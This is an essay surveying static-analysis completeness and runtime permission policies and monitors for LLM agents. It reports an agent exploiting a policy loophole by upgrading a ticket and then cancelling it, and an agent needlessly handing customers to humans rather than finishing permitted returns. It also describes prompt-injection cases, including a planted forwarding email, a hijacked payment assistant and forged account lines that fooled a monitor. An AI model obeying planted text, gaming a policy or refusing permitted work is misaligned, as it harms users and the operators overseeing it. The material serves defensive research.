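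Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) point out in *Elusive but Coverable* that even the identity abstraction isn't decidable, because testing whether a state belongs to an arbitrary set that a program can list is as hard as the halting problem. An analyser therefore can't really use it, and the only decidable abstraction that is complete for every program is the one that gives no information.

The proof constructs a program that exploits the rounding. For intervals, such a program could leave 1 and 3 unchanged, turn 2 into 100, and run forever on any other input. Starting from 1 or 3, it ends at 1 or 3, so the right description of the result is $[1, 3]$. But the interval analysis rounds the input set $\{1, 3\}$ to $[1, 3]$, which also contains 2, so its result is at least as wide as $[1, 100]$. Adding irrelevant lines to this program gives infinitely many others on which intervals fail.

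A refinement can fix a particular failure. Another of their programs starts with $x = 9$ and $y = 0$, then subtracts 1 from `x` and adds 1 to `y` until `x` reaches 0. It always ends with $y = 9$, but intervals show only that $y \geq 0$. Octagons, a finer abstraction that also records bounds on $x + y$ and $x - y$, give exactly 9. Octagons still lose precision on other code, such as the assignment `x = 2 * y`. They also don't help with the three-line program, because an octagon with one variable is just an interval.

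A standard construction refines an abstraction just enough to make it complete for given operations. Giacobazzi and colleagues warn that in most practical cases, applying it to all the assignments and tests in a program would likely produce the program's concrete states, with no abstraction left.

Refining a complete abstraction can make it incomplete. "Don't know" is complete for the three-line program, but intervals, which refine it, are not. Completeness compares an analysis's answer with the best answer its own descriptions could express. Intervals can express a more precise best answer, so the analysis can fall short of it while still giving an answer no worse than "don't know".

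The precision of an analysis can depend on how a programmer writes the code. If $y = 2$ and $z = 3$, the expressions `y * z` and `y * (z - 1) + y` both equal 6. A sign analysis finds that `y * z` is positive, because the product of two positive numbers is positive. It cannot determine the sign of the longer expression, because subtracting one positive number from another can give a result of any sign. A programmer could remove the resulting false alarm by rewriting one line, without refining the abstraction.

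It would help to know in advance which programs an abstraction handles exactly. Giacobazzi and colleagues prove that, for any non-trivial decidable abstraction, no procedure can list exactly the programs for which the abstraction is complete, or exactly those for which it is incomplete. They instead provide proof rules that certify completeness for some programs, and suggest that tools give lower priority to alarms from analyses without a certificate.

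Carpenter and Giacobazzi define completeness by the function a program computes, so rewriting the code makes no difference, and they require precision on only one set of inputs. Deciding whether a program qualifies is still impossible unless the abstraction always returns "don't know" or describes that set exactly. But they also prove that a procedure can list qualifying programs so that every qualifying function appears at least once, although the list omits many of the programs that compute it.

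Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, observes that designers of real tools often give up completeness when they choose the abstraction, and may then have little reluctance to give up more. Many use widening, which forces a slow analysis to settle by jumping to looser bounds. As a result, a seemingly unimportant change to the program can determine whether the analysis succeeds.

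### Models that can answer "unknown"

An ordinary abstract model over-approximates what the program can do, so it can prove that an error never happens but cannot by itself prove that one does. Some models also include an under-approximation, using two kinds of step between cells. A may-step from A to B means some state in A might move to B. A must-step means every state in A has a step to B. Every must-step is also a may-step, and the program's real steps lie between the two.

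For the three-line program, the whole numbers can go into six cells, listed here in the order in which the program visits them:

$$\{9,10\} \to \{7,8\} \to \{5,6\} \to \{3,4\} \to \{1,2\} \to \{-1,0\}$$

All five arrows are must-steps, because subtracting 2 from either member of a cell leads to the next cell. Only some questions have a definite answer in this model.

| Claim | Answer |
|---|---|
| The program can stop after five passes through the loop | True |
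| The program can stop after four passes | False |
| The program can stop with $x = 0$ | Unknown |

The last answer is "unknown" because one member of the final cell is 0 and the other is not. Splitting that cell into $\{-1\}$ and $\{0\}$ makes it certain in each new cell whether the value is 0, but it makes the steps uncertain. The cell $\{1,2\}$ now has a may-step to each new cell and a must-step to neither, since 1 leads to −1 and 2 leads to 0.

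Models can therefore store the same uncertainty in different places, and several formalisms exist for this. Partial Kripke structures allow unknown facts about states, modal transition systems have may-steps and must-steps, and Kripke modal transition systems allow both. Godefroid and Jagadeesan (2003), in *On The Expressiveness of 3-Valued Models*, prove that all three are equally expressive by showing how to translate a model from any one into the others. For instance, to turn unknown facts into uncertain steps, they add one extra state. A fact that is true of a state becomes a must-step from that state to the extra one, an unknown fact becomes a may-step, and a false fact becomes no step. Each translation takes time proportional to the size of the model. It also converts the question along with the model and preserves the answer, so switching between these formalisms cannot turn an "unknown"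 into a "true" or a "false".

Some formalisms are more expressive. Splitting the final cell in the example had an odd side effect. The claim that the program can stop after five passes was true in the six-cell model, but no must-step now leads out of $\{1,2\}$, so the answer becomes "unknown". A must-hypertransition solves this by leading to a set of cells. It records that every state in $\{1,2\}$ moves to $\{-1\}$ or $\{0\}$ without settling which. Gazda and Willemse (2012), in *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction*, prove that models with these hypertransitions are strictly more expressive than Kripke modal transition systems, by the definition of expressiveness that Godefroid and Jagadeesan use. (An earlier paper had found the two equivalent, but with a different definition.)

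Gazda and Willemse also discuss tree automata, a still more powerful formalism. Every true property in a very broad logic can be proved using some finite model of this kind. They consider tree automata mainly of theoretical importance because the abstraction is so complex to compute. Rice's theorem still applies, because a suitable finite model can exist for each true property even though no algorithm finds one in every case.

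Some unknown answers come from the way a tool evaluates a question, and more careful evaluation can resolve them without refining the model. Suppose two facts, $p$ and $q$, are either both true or both false in every state. Then the claim "$p$ holds after every possible next step, but $q$ does not" must be false. If the model has one uncertain step, to a state where both facts are false, each half of the claim is unknown, and the usual rule makes the whole claim unknown too. Godefroid and Jagadeesan describe a more thorough method, which checks whether any way of filling in the uncertain parts would make the claim true. Here none would, so the answer is "false". If the thorough method is also inconclusive, only a less abstract model can help.

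A tool can also report more than "unknown". *Conditional Model Checking* (2011) proposes that when a model checker cannot finish, it should return a condition under which the program is safe. The user then knows what still has to be verified.

A permission policy can also use the third answer, permitting a wholly safe cell, forbidding a wholly unsafe one and returning "unknown" for a mixed one. In the payment example with four cells, only one cell is not mixed. It contains 45 payments of 500 dollars or more to payees in the history, all of them appropriate. A monitor could permit those 45 with no misses or false blocks and return "unknown" for the other 955. Each of those 955 must eventually either go through or not, and if the monitor decides using the same two observations, it faces the original trade-off again.

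### Tools for narrow families of programs

Impossibility results that cover all programs do not rule out tools that target one family of programs. Astrée is one such tool, a static analyser for C and C++ that Patrick Cousot's group in Paris first released in 2002. It lists every possible run-time error of certain kinds, such as division by zero, and specialises in safety-critical embedded code. Airbus is one of its main industrial users. Astrée has dedicated techniques for a few constructions that control software relies on heavily, including rate limiters and digital filters, which smooth a stream of measurements.

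A simplified filter shows why such techniques matter. Suppose that `x` and `y` start between −1 and 1, and that a program repeats this update forever:

```
x, y = 0.6*x - 0.6*y, 0.6*x + 0.6*y
```

After one update, intervals allow both variables to be as large as 1.2, then 1.44, and after ten updates about 6.2. The bounds keep growing, so an interval analysis warns that the numbers may become too large for the computer to store. But writing $x'$ and $y'$ for the new values gives

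$$x'^2 + y'^2 = 0.72\,(x^2 + y^2).$$

Every update moves the point $(x, y)$ closer to the origin, so no update leads out of the circle $x^2 + y^2 \leq 2$. Since this circle contains all the starting points, neither variable ever exceeds 1.42. An abstraction that can describe circles proves this bound in one step, but one that uses only intervals cannot prove it, however carefully the intervals are chosen.

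Such an abstraction is still incomplete for infinitely many programs, but few of them may be programs that anyone wants to analyse. According to Giacobazzi and colleagues, a designer typically picks representative programs, builds an abstraction that suits them, tries it on new programs and refines it where it falls short. After that, the abstraction is incomplete mainly for uncommon or pathological programs. Someone who corrects an agent's rules whenever a labelled example exposes a mistake follows a similar process.

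*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) measured how often over-approximation was to blame when a verifier failed to find a proof. The experiment used small decision trees that control a simulated system. (Reinforcement learning calls such a controller a policy, but it chooses actions and does not restrict them.) The verifier uses simple shapes, such as boxes, to enclose the states that the system can reach, and follows these shapes step by step. A verdict of "safe" is a proof, while "unsafe" may be a false alarm.

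In one task, a car has to gain enough momentum to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. For each of six controllers, König and colleagues divided the car's possible starting positions into 1,024 regions. The verifier failed to find a proof for 2,737 regions in total. They simulated 1,024 runs from each unproved region, and in 2,698 of these regions at least one run missed the goal. At most 39 of the failed proofs, or 1.4 per cent, could therefore be due to over-approximation.

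In nearly all these regions, the controller was at fault, so a finer analysis could not have produced a proof. König and colleagues instead retrained controllers on the regions without a proof, and in 53 of 60 attempts obtained one that provably reaches the goal from every starting position. Retraining without this guidance succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts.

Over-approximation mattered more in their other task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They divided the part of the starting region that led to the first apparent violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, the verifier could then prove every box safe beyond the step at which it had reported the violation. But finer analysis needs more memory, and the verifier ran out in 40 of the 48 retraining runs for this task. It proved none of the resulting controllers safe for the full 200 steps.

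Both tasks are favourable cases for a verifier. The physics is known exactly, two to four numbers describe the state, and the proof covers a fixed number of steps, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

We can also infer little from the figure of 39 about how common mixed cells are. One failing run out of 1,024 was enough to show that a region was rightly unproved, even if all the others succeeded. For one of the pole-balancing controllers, König and colleagues sampled 100 million starting states and found 12 from which the controller failed within 200 steps. That starting region is correctly labeled "unsafe" if a proof must cover every start, but a rule that forbade the whole region would block almost nothing but safe runs.

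## How the argument applies to fixed policies for LLM agents

Giving every behaviour its own cell removes all the mixed cells if each behaviour is always safe or always unsafe. But when an assistant takes requests in ordinary language, the same behaviour can be safe or unsafe depending on the request. For example, sending Maya 40 dollars is safe if the user asked for the refund but unsafe if they asked only for a summary of their inbox, even though the tool calls, amount, payee and results are the same.

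### One behaviour under two requests

Let $S_r$ be the safe set when the user's request is $r$. A fixed policy that doesn't read the request has the same permitted set $P$ for every request. It makes no false blocks only if $P$ contains every behaviour that is safe under at least one request. It makes no misses only if every behaviour in $P$ is safe under all requests:

$$\text{no false blocks: } \bigcup_r S_r \subseteq P \qquad\qquad \text{no misses: } P \subseteq \bigcap_r S_r.$$

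Both can hold only if $S_r$ is the same for every request the agent might receive. The 40-dollar payment is in the union but not in the intersection, so the policy must either permit it during an inbox summary or forbid it during a refund. This is the mixed-cell argument applied to a cell that contains one behaviour under several requests. Recording the agent's behaviour in more detail cannot split such a cell, because only the request differs.

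As before, users do not need every safe behaviour. A fixed policy can serve all requests without misses if every action needed for one request would also be acceptable under every other request. Looking up the weather meets this condition, but payments, deletions and outgoing messages usually do not.

Tsai and Bagdasarian made this argument about agents in 2025, under the name "contextual agent security". Their opening example is deleting an email. Whether this is appropriate depends on the email's contents and the user's goal. People who write rules in advance cannot foresee every context, so their rules restrict too much in some contexts and allow too much in others. Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that this was tolerable while computer systems had narrow jobs. A system that operates in more kinds of context needs a policy with finer distinctions.

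The refund and inbox summary examples come from Tiffany and colleagues, who restated the argument in 2026 (Tsai and Bagdasarian are among the co-authors). They also explain why the problem is less severe for ordinary software. A developer knows what a program is for and can list its appropriate actions in advance. A general assistant's only purpose known in advance is to do what the user asks, which rules out almost no actions.

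Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the two simple fixed policies described earlier on 20 tasks involving files and email, such as backing up important files. They averaged the results over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Denied inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: forbid every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

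For the last column, they planted an email asking the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee's address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email into categories. The task-specific policies allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

The two fixed policies fail in opposite directions, as the argument predicts, but both are extreme. Every task required changing a file or mailbox, so a policy that forbade all changes was bound to score zero. Tsai and Bagdasarian did not test anything in between, such as a fixed rule that allows forwarding only to a short list of addresses. Their experiment therefore does not show how well the best fixed policy would have done.

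A fixed policy can also take the request into account. It could permit payments only if the request contains the word "refund". A plain request for an inbox summary could then never lead to a payment. But the policy would permit a payment after "Has anyone asked me for a refund this week?", which doesn't authorise one, and would block the payment that "Pay Maya back" does authorise. The keyword splits one mixed cell into two smaller cells that are still mixed. A longer list of keywords would help further, but users can phrase a request in more ways than anyone can list.

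### Two harmless tools that leak a key

A fixed policy may lack more than the request. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old project, and then to publish the new project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The configuration file contains a private API key, which works like a password for an online service, so publishing the project exposes the key. Adam and colleagues observed this with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku.

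Nobody attacked the agent here, and the user asked for both steps. Knowing the request would not have been enough to prevent the leak, because copying a configuration file and publishing the result is usually fine. Whether it is harmful depends on what the file contains.

Adam and colleagues conclude that static, global policies cannot prevent such leaks except through blanket restrictions, such as cutting off network access, which they expect users to disable quickly. This is true of a policy that judges each call separately by its tool name, but not of all fixed policies. A rule that forbids sending anything out after reading a file would stop the leak, although it would also stop most legitimate publishing. A rule that scans files for text resembling a key, and refuses to publish any that contain it, would block much less. Someone could write either rule before the agent received its task.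 The scanning rule works better because it checks whether a file seems to contain a key, but it misses keys that don't match the patterns it scans for.

### What carries over from verification

Rice's theorem does not limit a monitor, which checks one actual run rather than every possible one. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool that writes a file to whatever location the caller specifies. A static analysis must assume the location could be anything, so it must reject the tool under a policy that allows writing only to the project folder. A sandbox intercepts the write as it happens and can check the actual location, so it can allow `workspace/test/tests.py` and block `$HOME/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when the user opens a terminal.

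Tiffany and colleagues take advantage of the same difference. Policy notations designed for static analysis often allow only simple equality tests on data, so that questions about the policy remain decidable. Their monitor only has to check the values that actually occur, not all possible values, so a policy can use an ordinary Python function as a condition.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of check. Under one of its rules, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after a check that none of its flights has already been flown. Before the agent acts, a language model drafts a plan, and a theorem prover tries to show that every path through the plan obeys the rule. To make this feasible, plans may not contain loops, and the prover gets ten seconds for each step. In one experiment, 65 of 68 plans passed within the eight retries allowed.

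While the agent runs, a monitor checks the same rule by searching the calls made so far for a successful flown-flight check on the same reservation. This search needs no theorem prover and takes negligible time. It also works when the proof has failed or the agent has departed from its plan.

The mixed-cell argument still applies to the monitor, because the argument depends on what the monitor can observe, not on how much it can compute.

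Agents are harder than programs in one respect. The refinement loop for programs separates spurious counterexamples from real bugs by trying to follow each counterexample with real states. There is no comparable test for a blocked payment, because whether the payment was appropriate depends on what the user wanted, and a monitor's log doesn't record that. Someone has to examine the case before deciding which cell to split.

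### How often general rules fire on harmless runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error for a set of fixed rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They applied the rules to recordings from three existing collections rather than running an agent. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an assistant. STAC contains 483 attacks in which individually harmless tool calls lead up to a harmful step, and R-Judge contains 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

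They wrote five general rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Each rule requires approval before a certain kind of action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings and devices.

| Recorded runs | Runs on which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
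| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o. With only 123 harmless runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the middle row is 22.0 to 37.8 per cent. Across the 22 models for which AgentDojo supplies recordings, the rate ranged from 16.7 to 34.8 per cent.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) correctly cites the 29.3 per cent as the share of harmless runs on which the rules fired. A monitor would not necessarily make that share of tasks fail, because after a block the agent might have found another way to do the task, or the user might have given permission. Kekatos and colleagues say that they measured potential blocks, not failed tasks.

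The rules also could not work as intended on these recordings. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve a proposed action. The rules therefore fired on every action of a risky kind. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. They also examined recordings from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the user and agent converse, and found that in 52.5 per cent of runs the user had given explicit permission before a change. The same rules might fire much less often there.

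The study used AgentDojo to test a policy whose cells are kinds of action, and its results are quite direct evidence about mixed cells. Kekatos and colleagues explain that an action such as sending email "is both the attack and the job". In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, where agents rarely move money or send data out, the rules flagged 16.5 per cent of successful attacks and 11.1 per cent of harmless runs.

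They then let the policy observe whether the payee appears in the structured account data. Two of the banking runs show why this matters. Both make the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice and the money goes to an account that the transaction history lists for that supplier. In the attack, the account number appears only in the text of a planted email. The refined rule fires only when the payee is absent from the structured data. On the 25 harmless banking runs, this reduced firings from 11 to 6, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. (These figures are for the money rule alone, so they are lower than the earlier ones.) Twenty-five runs are very few, but on 700 harmless banking runs from all the models, the refined rule removed 75 firings.

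The new observation also gave attackers something to forge. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, formatted like an account record and naming the attacker. The refined rule then accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94.0 per cent of cases. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made. The forged lines no longer worked, and neither detection nor the number of harmless firings changed. An attacker who could tamper with the lookup tool would still get through.

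Some harm cannot be identified from the kind of action an agent takes. On R-Judge, the five general rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe records, the harm was in the content of a text, such as bad advice or leaked private details.

Zheng and colleagues ran their own experiment, which shows the difference between a coarse and a precise check especially clearly. An agent reads a database record, decides on an action, and tries to carry it out, but another program may have changed the record in the meantime. Suppose the agent wants to promote a validated snapshot of some data. If the snapshot has since failed validation, the promotion is unsafe. If someone has only added an audit note, nothing important has changed. Both events give the record a new version number.

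A guard that blocked whenever the version number had changed stopped 80 per cent of actions after harmless changes, a figure that depends on how many of the 1,600 scripted harmless changes affected the version number. A guard that tested the conditions for the action, such as whether validation had passed, blocked none of these actions. Both guards prevented every unsafe write in the main test. But Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the stated conditions did not mention, and the second guard missed all five. It separated harmful changes from harmless ones only when the relevant conditions had been written down.

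### Rejecting combinations of tools in advance

A policy can also decide which tools an agent may use together before the agent makes any call. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Microsoft. (This is not the Schneider who proved the limits of monitors in 2000.) Each tool has a sensitivity level (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted) and a flag for whether it sends data outside the organisation. When an agent requests a set of tools, the system combines their policies and either starts the session or rejects the combination.

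In its default mode, the system rejects any combination of tools with different sensitivity levels, because the agent might pass data from a more sensitive tool to a less sensitive one. A second mode allows mixed levels inside the organisation. It tracks the highest level the session has reached and still stops anything above Public from going to an outbound tool.

Schneider and colleagues assembled a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies and tried every combination.

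| Combinations | Rejected in the default mode | Rejected in the second mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 triples of policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| 4,960 triples of tools | 90.7% | 47.4% |

The fall from 95.5 to 60.5 per cent applies to triples of policies. Rates for triples of tools are lower because several tools can share a policy.

These figures are not rates of false blocks, because the study counted each combination once, whether or not any task would need it, and did not label combinations as legitimate or dangerous. Schneider and colleagues point out that the rates also depend on how the 16 policies are divided among the four levels. A catalogue in which most tools had the same level would produce far fewer rejections.

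In the catalogue, the file-reading tool is Confidential and the to-do list tool is Internal, so the default mode blocks a coding agent from using both. The second mode allows this pair. Both modes block file reading combined with web search, because the search tool sends data outside. But in a given session, the file reader might open only public documents. "File reading plus web search" is therefore a mixed cell, which contains both the leak of a confidential report and a harmless search about a public manual.

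Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their advance check cannot distinguish such sessions. Their system has a later check that can, because it reads the sensitivity label of each document as the agent opens it. But the later check runs only in sessions that the advance check has accepted, so it can add blocks but cannot undo those made by the advance check.

Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by comparing the consequences of each kind of error. Rejecting a legitimate combination inconveniences the user, but the organisation can see the rejection and correct the policy. If the system accepts an unsafe combination, the organisation may be unable to undo the damage.

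This is a good reason to favor false blocks, but it doesn't settle how strongly to favor them. In the example of the thousand payments, a complete ban was worthwhile only if a theft was at least 45 times as bad as a false block. Recovering from a false block also requires someone to review the rejections. The system helps by naming the rule responsible, but it cannot determine whether the rejection was a mistake. And if Adam and colleagues are right that users soon disable blanket restrictions, a policy with too many false blocks may prevent nothing.

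### Agents with a narrow purpose

The choice between permitting theft and forbidding refunds arises because a general assistant may receive almost any request. Many agents have a narrower job. An airline's booking agent, for example, has a short list of tools, a database of reservations and a set of company rules, all in place before the first customer writes in. The airline also decides what counts as acceptable. Whether a customer may cancel a ticket depends on the fare conditions, however the customer phrases the request. $S_r$ therefore varies much less between requests than it does for a general assistant.

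Critics of fixed policies accept that they can suit some agents. Tsai and Bagdasarian write that existing access control may suit agents with a limited purpose, and Tiffany and colleagues say that policies written in advance suit single-purpose agents. The disagreement is about how many useful agents have such a narrow purpose, and how well fixed rules work for them.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents. Of these, 85 per cent gave no rules precise enough to check, and many gave none at all and relied on the agent's common sense. An earlier draft of the study, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, reports that only five benchmarks had concrete rules that applied to all of an agent's tasks. All five were for agents with a narrow purpose, and none of the 55 benchmarks for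 general-purpose agents had such rules.

Some benchmarks for general-purpose agents even contradict each other. One requires agents always to ask permission before sharing private information, while another requires them to share it without asking when the social context makes this appropriate, so no fixed rule could satisfy both.

Hong and colleagues examined each rule for three narrow agents and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74 per cent. Of these, 95 per cent needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The researchers then measured how many tasks the agents completed with and without this enforcement. The agents had the rules in their instructions in both cases.

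| Agent | Enforceable requirements | Model | Tasks completed without enforcement | Tasks completed with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 42 of 51 | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service | 42 of 51 | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

The agents completed more tasks with enforcement in every row, though the airline differences are small enough to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking a call helps the agent because the error message shows which rule the call broke, so the agent can try something else. Without enforcement, between 20 and 78 per cent of runs broke at least one enforceable rule, depending on the benchmark, the model and whether the simulated user was trying to cause a violation. With enforcement, the figure was necessarily zero, because Hong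 and colleagues counted only violations that their code blocks.

These numbers may not generalise. Hong and colleagues could study only agents with concrete written rules, and fixed policies should work best for those agents. The medical benchmark had no safety rules, so they had to generate a policy with a language model, and they implemented only 23 of its 34 enforceable requirements. Ten of the other 11 needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for different drugs.

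He and colleagues report similar results for their system, Soteria, on a benchmark with 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. They wrote 24 rules for the airline tasks and 33 for the retail tasks, spending a few hours on each set. The agents never broke these rules with any of the four models tested. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0 per cent of the airline tasks and 90.4 per cent of the retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0 and 46.5 per cent for the best of the other methods.

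The fixed rules account for only part of the improvement, because Soteria also gives the agent a new plan for each request. Without the plans, Opus often gathered the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human employee instead of making the exchange or return. This excessive caution caused most of its failures in the retail tasks, and a plan that names the next action is an obvious remedy.

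Fixed rules without plans did less well. In the retail tasks, Opus completed 53.5 per cent with no guardrail, ignoring violations, and 44.7 and 35.1 per cent with two other rule-based monitors. This is some evidence that enforcement can reduce task completion, although each task was attempted only once. When He and colleagues added the monitor to an agent that already had plans, completion did not fall. In the airline tasks, it rose from 54 to 60 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

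Narrow agents still have mixed cells. Under the airline policy in Hong and colleagues' study, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code cannot reliably detect whether a customer has done so. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead block the compensation tool until the customer uses the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but the rule has the same weakness as searching a request for the word "refund".

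A fixed rule can also require the program to ask the user for a missing fact. A customer who wants to change seats does not want to lose the booking, even if the fare conditions would allow a cancellation. Hong and colleagues consider one check that makes the program itself ask for confirmation before it cancels a ticket. The rule stays the same, but the customer's answer gives the monitor information that the reservation database doesn't contain.

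Some of the mixed cells in Soteria's rules exist because the rules leave out details. One rule permits cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class or the booking is insured. In a sample plan for the same airline, insurance counts only if the customer is cancelling because of health or weather. The monitor's rule doesn't check the reason, so it allows an insured customer to cancel after changing their mind.

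Another case is harder to fix. In one airline task, an agent without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since business tickets qualify for cancellation. The agent received full marks on the benchmark, but He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit. Forbidding all upgrades would be absurd, because passengers ordinarily buy them to get a better seat. A rule against cancelling a ticket upgraded in the same conversation would block the workaround, but it would also stop a passenger from cancelling if they upgraded in good faith and learned minutes later that they could not travel.

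## What more expressive policy languages gain

The airline agent's workaround is to upgrade a ticket and then cancel it. To stop this, a monitor that checks the cancellation needs a policy that can refer to the earlier upgrade. Several recent policy languages allow such references. Some of their features give policies access to new information, while others only allow more rules about information that policies could already use.

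### From tool lists to questions for a judge

A list of allowed tools can allow or block payments, but it can't distinguish one payment from another. A policy that also constrains arguments, the values an agent passes to a tool, can distinguish payments by amount and payee. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule names an event, some conditions to check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob, the user's son. The rule requires the user to confirm any transfer unless the recipient is a family member.

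All of a rule's conditions must hold, and an author can negate any of them. Several such rules together can express every combination of "and", "or" and "not", so the limit is which conditions are available. The call does not include whether Bob is family, so the condition that checks this is code that has to look up the answer elsewhere. This lookup gives the policy a new fact.

Tiffany and colleagues point out that constraints on arguments are not enough for the refund. Nobody can write Maya's name into the policy beforehand, because the assistant finds out who sent the money only by reading the payment history.

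Rules about the order of calls can require the assistant to read the history before it pays, or allow one refund and block a second. No check on a single call can block only the second refund, because the two calls are identical.

A rule that checks only the sequence of tool calls can miss violations. Suppose a shop's agent must look up an order before cancelling it. If the rule compares only tool names, the agent can look up one order and cancel another. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a language that avoids this by letting a rule consider only earlier events that concern the same customer, conversation or order. In a similar language, *MENTOR* (2026), whoever writes the rule has to specify how the two calls must match. *MENTOR* also converts natural-language requests into records that resemble tool calls, so its rules can refer to what the user asked for.

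Tiffany and colleagues' system, Sapien, distinguishes Maya from the stranger because its policies can compare a payee with the stored payment history.

Some conditions depend on what a text means. If the user asks the assistant to send Alice a summary of `notes.md`, code can check that the assistant has read the file and is writing to Alice, but not that the summary is faithful. Sapien lets a condition include a yes/no question, which a language model judge answers after receiving only the two texts. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between properties that a program can check from the data and properties, such as "contains personal information", that only a fallible judge can evaluate.

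| Rules about | New information | What the policy can now separate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | Which tool the agent calls | A payment from an email |
| Arguments | Amount and payee | 40 dollars from 400 dollars |
| Order of calls | Earlier calls | One refund from two |
| Earlier results | What the tools returned | Maya from a stranger |
| A judge's answer | None | A faithful summary from a false one |

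The last row adds no information because the policy could already read both texts. Faithful and false summaries were already in different cells, but the author could not state which cells were safe. A judge makes this possible, though it makes mistakes.

Some features make policies shorter without changing which sets a policy can permit. Sapien, for example, has an operator for two subtasks whose steps may alternate in any order. An author could write an equivalent policy without the operator, but that policy would grow very rapidly with the number of subtasks.

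Narrow agents may need few of these features. In the study by Hong and colleagues, only five enforceable requirements needed rules about the order of calls or the flow of information, and all five were for the medical agent. Checks on a single call covered 81 per cent of the enforceable airline requirements, 65 per cent of those for the in-car assistant and 47 per cent of the medical ones. These checks can cover so many requirements because they can consult a database. Soteria's monitor searches the agent's earlier calls to find out whether a flight has departed, but a program that looks this up in a database doesn't need to.

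### The refund policy as an automaton

Sapien's policies are not fixed. A language model writes one for each request before the assistant starts work, using only the request and the tools' documentation. For the refund, the policy could look like this:

```
list_transactions@history . send_money(
    recipient=PREDICATE(recent_sender),
    amount=PREDICATE(recent_amount))
```

The dot means "then", and `@history` stores the completed call and its result. The two predicates are short Python functions that each check whether one proposed value occurs among the payments that arrived in the past week.

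Sapien turns this expression into an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them. A transition for `list_transactions` leads from $q_0$ to $q_1$, and one for `send_money`, with its two conditions, leads from $q_1$ to $q_2$. When the assistant proposes a call, the monitor looks for a matching transition out of the current state. If it finds none, it denies the call. Otherwise the call runs, and the monitor moves to the next state and stores any result the policy specifies.

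Suppose the history shows 40 dollars from Maya, and a hijacked assistant tries everything it can.

| Proposed call | Decision | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Send Maya 40 dollars | Denied: no payment transition from $q_0$ | $q_0$ |
| Read the payment history | Allowed | $q_1$, history stored |
| Send Maya 400 dollars | Denied: wrong amount | $q_1$, history stored |
| Send 40 dollars to an unknown account | Denied: wrong payee | $q_1$, history stored |
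| Send Maya 40 dollars | Allowed | $q_2$, history stored |
| Send Maya 40 dollars | Denied: no transition left | $q_2$, history stored |

The call that sends Maya 40 dollars occurs three times, and the monitor allows it once. The first denial is a false block, but the user loses nothing from it.

Even this policy allows a payment the user could not have meant. Suppose Maya had sent 40 dollars and Omar 90. The user might have meant either of them, but 90 dollars to Maya would be wrong in both cases. The policy would allow it because each predicate receives only one argument, and both the name and the amount occur in the history. The monitor has the information it needs to reject this payment, but the policy language cannot express a condition that relates the two arguments.

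The current state does not always determine what comes next. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the assistant has to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and reply to a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with an email search, and the policy does not specify the search terms. A search for "Bob" could therefore start either subtask, so the monitor keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored results. After a search for "Acme", two ways of matching the searches to the subtasks remain. When the assistant then proposes to forward a message, the monitor discards the matching that does not have an Acme invoice stored in the right place.

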